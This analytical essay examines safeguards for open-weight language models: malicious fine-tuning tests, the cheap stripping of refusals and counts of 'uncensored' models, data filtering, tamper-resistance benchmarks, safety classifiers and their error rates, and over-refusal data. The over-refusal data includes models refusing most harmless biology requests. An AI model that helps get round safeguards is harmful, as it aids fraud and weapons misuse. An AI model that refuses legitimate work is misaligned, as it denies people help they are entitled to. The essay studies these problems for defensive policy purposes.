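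Muse Spark Open matters more because it is much more capable. In the launch post, Meta says the model met the thresholds for release but doesn't say which rating it received or whether anyone had fine-tuned it for harm. The biology rating would be especially informative. Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's other two ratings from Muse Spark 1.0 but not its biology rating, perhaps because Muse Spark had set off internal alerts about biological risks. If Meta had rated the hosted model as high in biology before adding safeguards, it would need to explain how it reduced the risk in an open version without the hosted filters.

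Meta's promised evaluation report should contain an answer. Under the framework, Meta publishes a report for each frontier release and updates it promptly when a closed model becomes open. The report should describe how Meta tried to draw out the model's capabilities, how much time and money it spent, and what access outside evaluators had. (In the launch post Meta refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". This may be a new name for the same policy, which Meta has renamed before.)

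On the day of release, Meta said only that the full report would be available soon. The framework requires "timely" publication, which allows Meta to publish the report after the weights are released. The delay might matter little for a hosted model, because Meta could still act on criticism of the report. But people will already have copies of Muse Spark Open by the time outsiders read its report.

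Several expert groups recommend making malicious fine-tuning a routine part of an open release, but there is little sign so far that other developers have done so. OpenAI did not repeat the experiment for its next open release, in October 2025. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* instead gives baseline safety evaluations comparing the new models with gpt-oss.

One obstacle is probably that malicious fine-tuning takes specialised data, experts in the dangerous field and a lot of computing power, which a small developer may not have. A public body could run the same procedure on many open models, which would give it the like-for-like comparison that OpenAI lacked. CAISI already tests downloaded copies of Chinese models, but it did not change the weights of GLM-5.2.

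## What happens to the safeguards once others can change the weights

As part of the malicious fine-tuning tests, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. OpenAI had good reason to expect this. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed the safeguards of other open-weight models, and note that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many of them.

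Removing refusals also costs far less than the seven-figure budget OpenAI imagined for its attacker. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) mentions a team that stripped most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. In a May 2026 NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, said that the work used to take a senior employee at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Most people who want a stripped version don't have to make one, because they can download a copy somebody else has altered.

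### How many stripped versions there are

Sokhansanj, of Drexel University, made the most detailed count so far by searching Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "unfiltered". After excluding models that don't produce text, such as image generators, he found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. These made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time.

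The figure of 8,608 is rough. The search terms included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models that people had adapted for fiction without removing safeguards. Nearly half of the repositories hold compressed copies, many presumably made from models that also appear in the dataset at full size, so there are probably fewer distinct models than repositories. But the search would have missed a stripped model with an uninformative name.

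Sokhansanj found that the number grew fastest in the second half of 2024, with jumps after major open releases, and that growth had slowed by the summer of 2025. Just over half of the repositories were based on Meta's Llama models. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen made up 16.6% of the repositories created before March 2025 and 32.1% of those created afterwards, as Qwen itself became more popular. People seem to remove safeguards from whichever models are already in demand, so a safety-tuned release that attracts users will probably also attract people who remove its safeguards.

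NPR gives a later count of over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated" on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. This is lower than Sokhansanj's total only because it covers one label, while he searched for more than a dozen terms. The tenfold growth may exaggerate the trend, since some of it could come from people switching methods. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models now outnumber those whose safeguards people removed by other methods. Switching is unlikely to explain most of the increase, though.

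Both counts predate the Muse models. Someone could publish a stripped copy of Muse Spark Open, but fewer people could run it. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's dataset is about 8 billion weights, which is small enough for a gaming graphics card, and Muse Spark Open is about a hundred times larger. Muse Glimmer and the smaller gpt-oss model are much closer in size to the models people usually strip.

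### What the altered models did when tested

A label such as "uncensored" is only a claim by whoever uploaded the model, so Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones for comparison. He gave each model 50 requests, nearly all phrased directly, without a jailbreak. One asked for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. GPT-5 graded the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj on 99.7% of a sample of 300 about whether the model had complied.

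On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered models. For openly harmful instructions, the category that includes the phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. About 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the changes had not obviously broken the models. Larger models did not comply more reliably than smaller ones, and some with 14 billion weights matched others with 70 billion.

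Only a few of the altered models had their original among the five unaltered ones, so the 61-point difference between the averages isn't a before-and-after measurement. One of the five, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of requests, and without it the unaltered average would be about 14%. Sokhansanj chose the 20 models from different families and favoured large, recent ones that looked deliberately modified, so the 80% average probably doesn't apply to all 8,608 repositories, some of which may not have had their safeguards removed.

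The requests also varied widely in how dangerous they were. Sokhansanj based some of them on Chinese and European regulations, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few people outside China would find alarming. Sokhansanj tested whether the models would answer but did not check whether a fraudster could have used what they wrote.

None of the 25 models Sokhansanj tested was gpt-oss or derived from it. He mentions gpt-oss when explaining how his dataset records the precision of the weights, so some of the 8,608 repositories may well be gpt-oss derivatives. But he stopped collecting data five weeks after OpenAI released the models, too soon to learn how many stripped versions people would eventually make. The best evidence about a stripped gpt-oss is therefore still OpenAI's experiment. OpenAI's altered copy refused almost nothing, while the models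 in Sokhansanj's test failed to comply with one request in five. A volunteer's version of gpt-oss might fall between the two, since OpenAI had better training methods than most volunteers.

### What the download counts show

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the altered models, but had no figures for about a tenth of the models. The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, the top ten 76.8% and the top 20 85.8%. (The study's abstract gives 60.6% as the share of the top 5% of accounts, but that would be about 65 accounts, which can't have a smaller share than the top 20.) Most of the suppliers appear to be individuals or small teams, and one account had 18.5% of the repositories.

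In theory, this makes stripped versions easier to control, because Hugging Face could cut off the source of most recorded downloads by removing the pages of 20 accounts. But others could upload the same files again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also says that platforms like Hugging Face host so many models that they struggle to find and remove those that break their rules.

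Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model. Someone who sets up a new machine may download the same file again, and a company that rents servers by the hour may do so every day. The counts also leave out copies passed between friends, downloads from other sites, and people who use a model through a hosting company. The last omission probably matters little here, because in October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

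Still, the counts give some idea of scale. Together, the altered models in Sokhansanj's dataset had about as many downloads as one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million downloads a month, a figure that probably dates from 2025. At that rate, it would match the altered models' combined total in a little over 14 months. Businesses that download the same file repeatedly may inflate the numbers for ordinary models more than for altered ones, so the true difference could be smaller. But most people who download an open-weight model probably take a version with whatever safeguards its developer gave it.

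### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the dangerous knowledge, so anyone who removes the refusals can use that knowledge without teaching the model anything new. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent this. If a model was never trained on a dangerous subject, a copy with its refusals removed will answer questions about it, but badly. To get good answers, an attacker would first have to find suitable material and train the model on it.

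Filtering training data can't replace refusals for every kind of harm. Writing a convincing phishing message requires knowledge of how banks and colleagues write, which a model also needs for ordinary office work. No developer could remove that knowledge and still have a useful model. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when developers remove data about a whole field of science or engineering. It doesn't seem to produce lasting changes in simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

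Biology is the most promising case. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it with models they trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what the researchers had filtered out of the training data. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words linked to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter used a small classifier to recheck the final-phase documents that the list had caught, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

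The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Someone who always chose the longest answer would get 46% of the original questions right, close to the 50% at which the researchers had stopped training their unfiltered model. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder format in which the model doesn't see the possible answers side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on general tests outside biology.

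O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights). According to the researchers, this was more than ten times what safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Training on unrelated text quickly undid the other safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge after it.

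The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could train for much longer, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then. The models are also small and not very capable, and the questions test factual recall rather than troubleshooting, where OpenAI found gpt-oss weakest. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding of resistance itself. They found on the same models that the filtered version's advantage can disappear, though they used short runs and repeated each only three times.

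Even if the resistance is real, filtering fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used a hosted model to help write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, then asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied the summary.

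This failure is serious for a model such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems too reassuring for a novice, who may not know what to look for or understand what they find. A model without knowledge of the field might have the same problems. Human experts search better than beginners, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test with large ones.

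### Why filtering seemed to make no difference in gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found no such effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini. OpenAI had halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. The two models do about equally well on general science and mathematics tests, so o4-mini should have been better at biology if the missing data mattered. The researchers gave both models the same anti-refusal training so that refusals wouldn't distort the scores, and gpt-oss still did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

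| | gpt-oss comparison | Deep Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the filtered model | 117 billion weights | 6.9 billion weights |
| Difference in training data | About half of several biology datasets | Nearly all documents that mention the subject |
| Compared with | o4-mini, a separately developed model | A model of the same design, trained on unfiltered text |
| Result | No clear effect on biology scores | Scores at chance level in the harder format |

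Casper and colleagues treat the gpt-oss result as a case where filtering didn't work, and suggest that whether filtering works may depend on the details. They add that developers' model cards often leave out how much data they filtered, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

The two results may not conflict. If a developer discards half of the hundreds of documents that contain a fact, a large model can probably still learn it from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove every document on the subject, and accepted that they would lose many harmless ones too. OpenAI also developed gpt-oss and o4-mini separately, so some other advantage of gpt-oss could have hidden a small loss.

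There is no good evidence that filtering gpt-oss's training data limits the biology knowledge in a copy with its refusals removed, though it may limit the most hazardous details. A developer could get stronger evidence by training a small model with and without the filter, as O'Brien and colleagues did, before spending millions on the large one.

### Attempts to make refusals harder to remove

Researchers have also tried to train safeguards that further fine-tuning can't easily undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method that its developers called the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. O'Brien and colleagues later left the method out of their own comparison because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

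The same thing has happened with other methods. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands of harmful examples or more, but when other teams attack such defences, the best of them last only several hundred training steps. The developers may have tested too few kinds of attack, since people who design a defence tend to try the attacks they had in mind when designing it.

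*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tries to make these tests more uniform. It tests attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of one Llama model with added defences. It scores each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model complied with a specific and convincing answer. It counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

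All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on each. The method from 2024 lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% without the defence. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Some did better against a much weaker attack, at best reducing one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07.

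Most of the models in these tests had 8 billion weights or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter. Hossain and colleagues did not test gpt-oss, the Muse models or models with filtered training data. Given what OpenAI found, there is no particular reason to think that gpt-oss would do better, but Meta could still show that its extra safety training makes Muse Spark Open's safeguards harder to remove.

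It isn't clear how much a better defence would achieve. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, depending on the model and the attack. A defence that made fine-tuning take a hundred times as long and cost a hundred times as much would discourage a casual user, but hardly a well-funded group. Once one person removes the safeguards and publishes the modified model, everyone else can download it.

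### The users who never look for a stripped version

Removable refusals are almost useless against a would-be poisoner, because once somebody has published a copy of gpt-oss without them, he doesn't need to alter the model himself, and he has every reason to look for such a copy. The hope of catching refused users depends on people who download a model and use it as it is, whose copies keep their safeguards no matter how many stripped versions exist.

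The security manager with the email filter is one of them if gpt-oss writes enough of her test messages. The safeguards on her company's copy also cover unplanned harms. A person who turns to a chatbot in a crisis will probably use whichever model is already installed, and the refusals OpenAI trained for conversations about self-harm could protect them. If the company had installed a model with little safety training, that protection would be missing, even though nobody had meant to remove it.

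Some people lose the safeguards without looking for a stripped version. Hossain and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. After this kind of training, an undefended Llama model with 8 billion weights had an average score of 0.35, far below the 0.85 it reached after malicious training. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident, and its staff may not notice unless they test the model again. This could affect many users of gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open, since OpenAI and Meta both encourage businesses to adapt their models. Imperfect defences might be most useful in these cases, because nobody is trying to defeat them.

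The size of the model probably also matters. Most people will use Muse Spark Open through a hosting company, and if OpenRouter's list from 2025 is typical, such companies rarely offer versions with the refusals removed. A user of gpt-oss-20b can switch to such a version as quickly as they can download a file, while a user of Muse Spark Open would have to find a willing host or rent expensive hardware. Muse Spark Open's refusals may therefore last longer in practice, even if they are just as easy to remove.

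Refusals can also push people such as the security manager towards stripped versions. A developer that trains its open model to refuse more often may therefore protect fewer people, depending on how many give up on the original. Filtering the training data avoids this problem because it limits every copy, including the stripped ones. But it would not help against the fraudster, whose phishing messages require nothing that a developer could leave out of the data.

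## Safety classifiers that other operators can run

A company that hosts an open-weight model can run a safety classifier on incoming requests, outgoing answers or both, as well as relying on the model's own refusals. Changes to the main model don't affect the classifier. If a hospital accidentally weakens the refusals while adapting the model to its records, the hospital's own classifier may still catch a harmful answer. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have all published classifiers that anyone can download.

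### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 as part of a set of free safety tools (Meta, *Announcing Purple Llama*, 2023). Developers could already use tools built to moderate online content, but *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) argues that these suit chatbots poorly because none treated a user's request differently from a model's answer, and each enforced a fixed policy that developers couldn't change.

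Llama Guard is a language model that Meta made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its input consists of a list of hazard categories, a conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, and a description of the output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, with the code for criminal planning. A filter that checked only requests would have let this answer through. An operator can use the probability that Llama Guard's first word is "unsafe" as a score and decide how high it must be to block a message.

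Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and Inan and colleagues trained the model on three quarters of them. In some training examples, they removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply only the listed categories, so an operator can drop one that doesn't suit its service.

The first version of Llama Guard was trained almost entirely on English. Meta's documentation for a later version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, lists eight supported languages. Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, has 12 billion weights, checks images as well as text, and uses 14 categories of harm, from violent crime to false information about elections. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still described it as the company's latest safeguard model in March 2026, a month before the first Muse model came out.

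An operator can use Llama Guard 4 to check requests, answers or both. If it checks only answers, the main model can respond safely to a bad request, for instance by telling someone in crisis where to get help. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, checking requests prevented more violations in some internal tests but caused more refusals. The category for non-violent crime covers fraud, scams and hacking, so the classifier could easily flag the security manager's request for phishing messages.

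### A classifier that reads the operator's own policy

Most classifiers are trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the policy behind the labels. They have to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the policy means retraining them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this model instead takes a written policy along with the text to be classified, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. The operator can read the reasoning and rewrite the policy if the verdict seems wrong.

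OpenAI based the model on Safety Reasoner, a tool it uses on its own services. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. It doesn't run the tool on everything, because reasoning takes time and computing power. In fields such as biology, a small, fast classifier first picks out the relevant conversations for Safety Reasoner to review. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some of OpenAI's launches.

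A host that serves security professionals could write a policy that allows phishing examples with an invented bank and no working link, but blocks finished messages in a real bank's name. The security manager could use these examples to test her filter, but the fraudster could add a real bank's name and a working link to them, so the policy would mainly slow him down.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, explains how to write these policies. In March 2026 OpenAI also published ready-made policies to protect teenagers. These cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reports that the policies can also work with other models, and that OpenAI was facing lawsuits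 from families of young people who died after long interactions with ChatGPT.

The teen policies address users' age, which refusals trained into the weights handle badly. Gpt-oss can't determine whether a user is 14, but a developer who builds a homework app knows who it is for. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't include all of its internal safeguards. It also warns that developers who can't turn a general safety goal into precise rules may filter too broadly.

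### Published accuracy

Developers report classifier accuracy in several ways. Recall is the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The F1 score combines the two at one setting of the classifier, while AUPRC summarises them over all settings. For both, higher is better and the maximum is 1, or 100%, but an F1 score can't be compared with an AUPRC score. The figures below come from Inan and colleagues, Meta's Llama Guard 4 model card, and OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

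| Classifier | Test set | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Meta's own, prompts | AUPRC | 0.945 |
| Llama Guard (2023) | Meta's own, answers | AUPRC | 0.953 |
| Llama Guard (2023) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | AUPRC | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard (2023) | ToxicChat | AUPRC | 0.626 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's own, English answers | F1 | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120b and 20b | OpenAI's own, several policies at once | Every label correct | 46.3% and 43.6% |
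| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120b and 20b | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 | 82.9% for both |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120b and 20b | ToxicChat | F1 | 79.3% and 79.9% |

Each company's classifier has an advantage on that company's own data. The first Llama Guard easily beat OpenAI's moderation service on Meta's test set, where OpenAI's service scored 0.764 on prompts. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored slightly lower than OpenAI's service. ToxicChat, which consists of real requests to a chatbot, is a more neutral test.

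The scores of 46.3% and 43.6% look poor partly because OpenAI counted a result as correct only if the model got every policy right. If a model is right 86% of the time on each of five policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 47% of the time. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of classifiers that take a policy as input, found that gpt-oss-safeguard did much better with one rule at a time than with a full policy. A host may therefore get better results from several short checks than from one long one, though it has to pay for each.

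OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's special training also added only two or three points on the two public tests. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored 80.4% on the moderation set and 76.7% on ToxicChat.

### Comparisons from 2026

The most useful independent comparison is *BELLS-O*, in which Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who don't sell classifiers, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Their test of requests had 1,100 clearly harmful prompts and 300 clearly harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b, given only a short instruction to label each prompt as harmful or not, caught 93.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones. That put it in the leading group,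 which did not include Llama Guard 4. A host that already runs gpt-oss-120b could therefore use it as the classifier too, although it took 0.72 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.19 for Qwen3Guard.

Other tests also suggest that Llama Guard 4 misses a lot of harmful content. In *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, Llama Guard 4 caught only 52.5% of harmful answers, while a classifier from the games company Roblox (2025) caught 86.3%. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 classifiers and found that Llama Guard 4 and a model labelled GPTSafeGuard, apparently gpt-oss-safeguard, missed unsafe content far more often than they blocked safe content.

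False-alarm rates differ much more between tests. *Exstill* (2026) is another developer's test of its own classifier. In it, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.8% of the harmless texts, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two smaller Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The larger Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms in the test by Waibl and colleagues. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the choice of harmless texts probably matters more, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases, which classifiers are most likely to misclassify.

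A classifier's false-alarm rate therefore depends on who is using the service. Someone asking for recipes will rarely make a request near the line between safe and unsafe, but a security researcher may do so all day. Similarly, when Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests inside jailbreaks, every specialised jailbreak detector they tested wrongly flagged more than a quarter of them. One detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

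### What false alarms cost

Suppose a host receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful requests and misses 10, but it also blocks 198 of the 9,900 legitimate requests, more than twice as many.

Most of the blocked requests are legitimate, even though the classifier correctly allows 98% of legitimate requests, because legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, about 96% of the blocked ones would be legitimate.

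The next table applies some measured error rates to the same 10,000 requests.

| Source of the error rates | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Legitimate requests blocked, of 9,900 | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| Llama Guard 4, from Meta | 69 | 1,089 | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b, from Waibl and colleagues | 94 | 30 | 24% |
| Ministral 3B, from Waibl and colleagues | 93 | 168 | 64% |

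The table doesn't rank the classifiers, because Meta used a different test set and tested Llama Guard 4 on answers rather than requests. Real traffic probably contains more borderline requests than the test by Waibl and colleagues, so the figure of 30 is likely too low. The figure of 1,089 may be too high if Meta's test set is harder than ordinary conversation.

Heavy users of a service are especially likely to have a legitimate request blocked. If each legitimate request has an independent 2% chance of being blocked, someone who sends 50 has a 64% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.98^50). The security manager's chance would be higher, since her requests resemble a fraudster's.

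False alarms can push users to less safe models, which a safety-tuned release is supposed to reduce. Suppose the 198 wrongly blocked requests come from 198 different people, 40% of them leave, and half of those who leave go to a less safe model. The host would then have sent about 40 legitimate users to a less safe model to stop 90 harmful requests. Some of the people behind those 90 requests would leave too, and they have more reason to look for a model that won't refuse.

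A host can reduce this problem without switching the classifier off. In the invented example, the classifier flags 288 requests, less than 3% of the total, which is few enough for a slower, more thorough model to review before the host blocks any of them. OpenAI uses a similar two-stage system for its own services. The host could also let a doubtful request through and check the answer instead, or ask the user for more information.

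### Companies that host open models

Hosting companies are the obvious place to run a classifier. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* lists Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI as ways to access that model. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends that developers filter all inputs to and outputs from a language model, but does not present this as a condition of use.

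It is hard to tell how many hosts follow that advice, because the evidence is indirect. In June 2026, Llama Guard 4's page on Hugging Face showed about 155,000 monthly downloads, but download counts are a poor measure of use, and many hosts may prefer another classifier or write their own. The page also lists Together AI as a provider of the classifier, so Together AI's customers can combine it with an open model, but the company doesn't necessarily check all of its traffic.

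Many businesses want hosts to run a classifier, because a chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice could embarrass the business or get it sued. But a classifier costs money and adds delay, and a host that blocks legitimate work may lose customers to a competitor offering the same model without a filter. Some hosts may prefer to leave the choice to the businesses that build apps on their service, since those businesses know more about their users.

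Classifiers help the strategy most when a refused user moves to a host whose policy fits their work better. The host can allow ordinary security testing while it keeps logs and blocks the worst requests. But if the host uses a general-purpose classifier at a strict setting, the user may be refused again, even if the open model would have answered.

### People who run a model at home

Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own computer has no reason to install a program that checks their requests and might block them. If a classifier comes with the software, they can usually turn it off. That takes much less effort than removing refusals from the weights, because the classifier is a separate program. Publishing a classifier alongside an open model therefore does not restrain a fraudster who downloads only the model.

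A few home users have a reason to run a safety classifier. A parent could put one with the teen policies between a child and a local model. People who let an agent read their email may want protection from prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in a message or web page. Waibl and colleagues found that a specialised detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of such attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. Users have good reason to leave this kind of filter on because it protects them from other people, but it doesn't limit what they can ask the model to do.

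## Which open models refused users turn to

A safety-tuned open model helps a refused user only if it answers the request that the hosted service turned down. If it refuses too, the user will probably look for a less careful model. But a model that answers every request has no effective safeguards. Safety-tuned open models can therefore be an alternative only for requests that a hosted service refuses but a careful developer would still let a downloaded model answer.

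### Four kinds of refused request

How many such requests there are depends on why services refuse.

| Kind of request | Example | Could a safety-tuned release satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but refused by mistake | A biologist wants to design a molecule that binds to a human protein | Yes, if it makes fewer mistakes |
| Lawful, but against the service's rules | A novelist wants a sex scene between two adults | Only if the developer sets looser rules for it |
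| Legitimate from some people only | The security manager wants 200 phishing messages | Partly, but it would help a fraudster too |
| Meant to cause harm | The fraudster wants the same messages | It shouldn't |

Mistaken refusals are the easiest kind to fix, because an open model comes without the hosted service's filters and its developer can train it to judge such requests better.

Companies decide which lawful requests their services refuse. A company might prohibit sexual fiction on a chatbot that children can reach but allow it from a model that an adult runs at home. It would then have to train the open model to follow different rules from the chatbot's.

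Requests for help with security testing are harder to handle because a downloaded model, unlike a hosted service, can't check who the user is beyond what the user says. Accepting every user's claim would help fraudsters, but if the model refuses everyone, security managers will go elsewhere.

Explaining the purpose of a request may even make refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused more often when a prompt contained words such as "exploit" or stated that the student had permission.

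People who want to cause harm have little use for a safety-tuned release, and they have other options. Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum where someone asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended a tool that removes refusals. Some legitimate users also want models altered this way. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, said police may use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

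### Mistaken refusals in biology

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate biology requests. They wrote 141 protein-design requests in sets of three. Each set describes the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They sent every request five times to each of 19 models. As a check, they also wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any well-designed model should refuse.

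| Model | Access | Refused harmless requests | Refused openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 57.9% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | Hosted | 3.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open weights | 91.5% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open weights | 0.4% | 89.3% |
| GLM-5 | Open weights | 0.4% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open weights | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than three quarters of the harmless requests, while the previous version, Opus 4.6, refused a third. Opus 4.6 already refused all of the riskiest of the 141 requests, so the stricter version could not improve on it there. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same reason, which Weidener and colleagues consider consistent with a filter that applies a few standard responses. A biologist refused by such a filter might get an answer from an open model, even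 one trained just as carefully.

The results for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super are the most encouraging for the strategy. It answered almost every harmless request and refused most of the openly harmful ones, so a biologist who switched to it would lose little help with harmless work, and some safeguards against misuse would remain. DeepSeek V3.2 was just as helpful with harmless work but refused almost nothing. For the strategy to reduce harm, safety-tuned models would have to replace models like DeepSeek V3.2.

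The study didn't include gpt-oss or the Muse models, but Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, tested gpt-oss-120b and Muse Glimmer on another set of biology questions. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each answered at least 97.7% of the harmless questions. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk questions and gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%. Apart from Beam, no other model refused more than 35.9%. Reflection's harmless questions may have been easier than those in RefusalBench, so the results don't prove that gpt-oss would answer the questions Claude refused. Still, neither model seems to refuse biology questions indiscriminately.

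Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of harmless requests in RefusalBench, yet Reflection found that it refused or redirected only 52.4% of harmful requests about biological weapons. Weidener and colleagues reached the model through a commercial service, whose filters may have added refusals, though the difference in questions could also explain the gap. A user refused by a hosted copy of an open model may therefore get an answer from the same model run at home.

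### Everyday requests and grey areas

Reflection also ran a broader test that covers mistaken refusals outside biology. It took 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used a language model to judge whether each response was a refusal. In a separate test, Reflection used human-written conversations covering 15 kinds of harm, two of which are in the table. For those two, it counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or steered the user towards something else.

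| Model | Refused ordinary prompts | Refused harmful hacking requests | Refused disallowed sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.3% | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Muse Glimmer | 4.2% | 87.8% | 71.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
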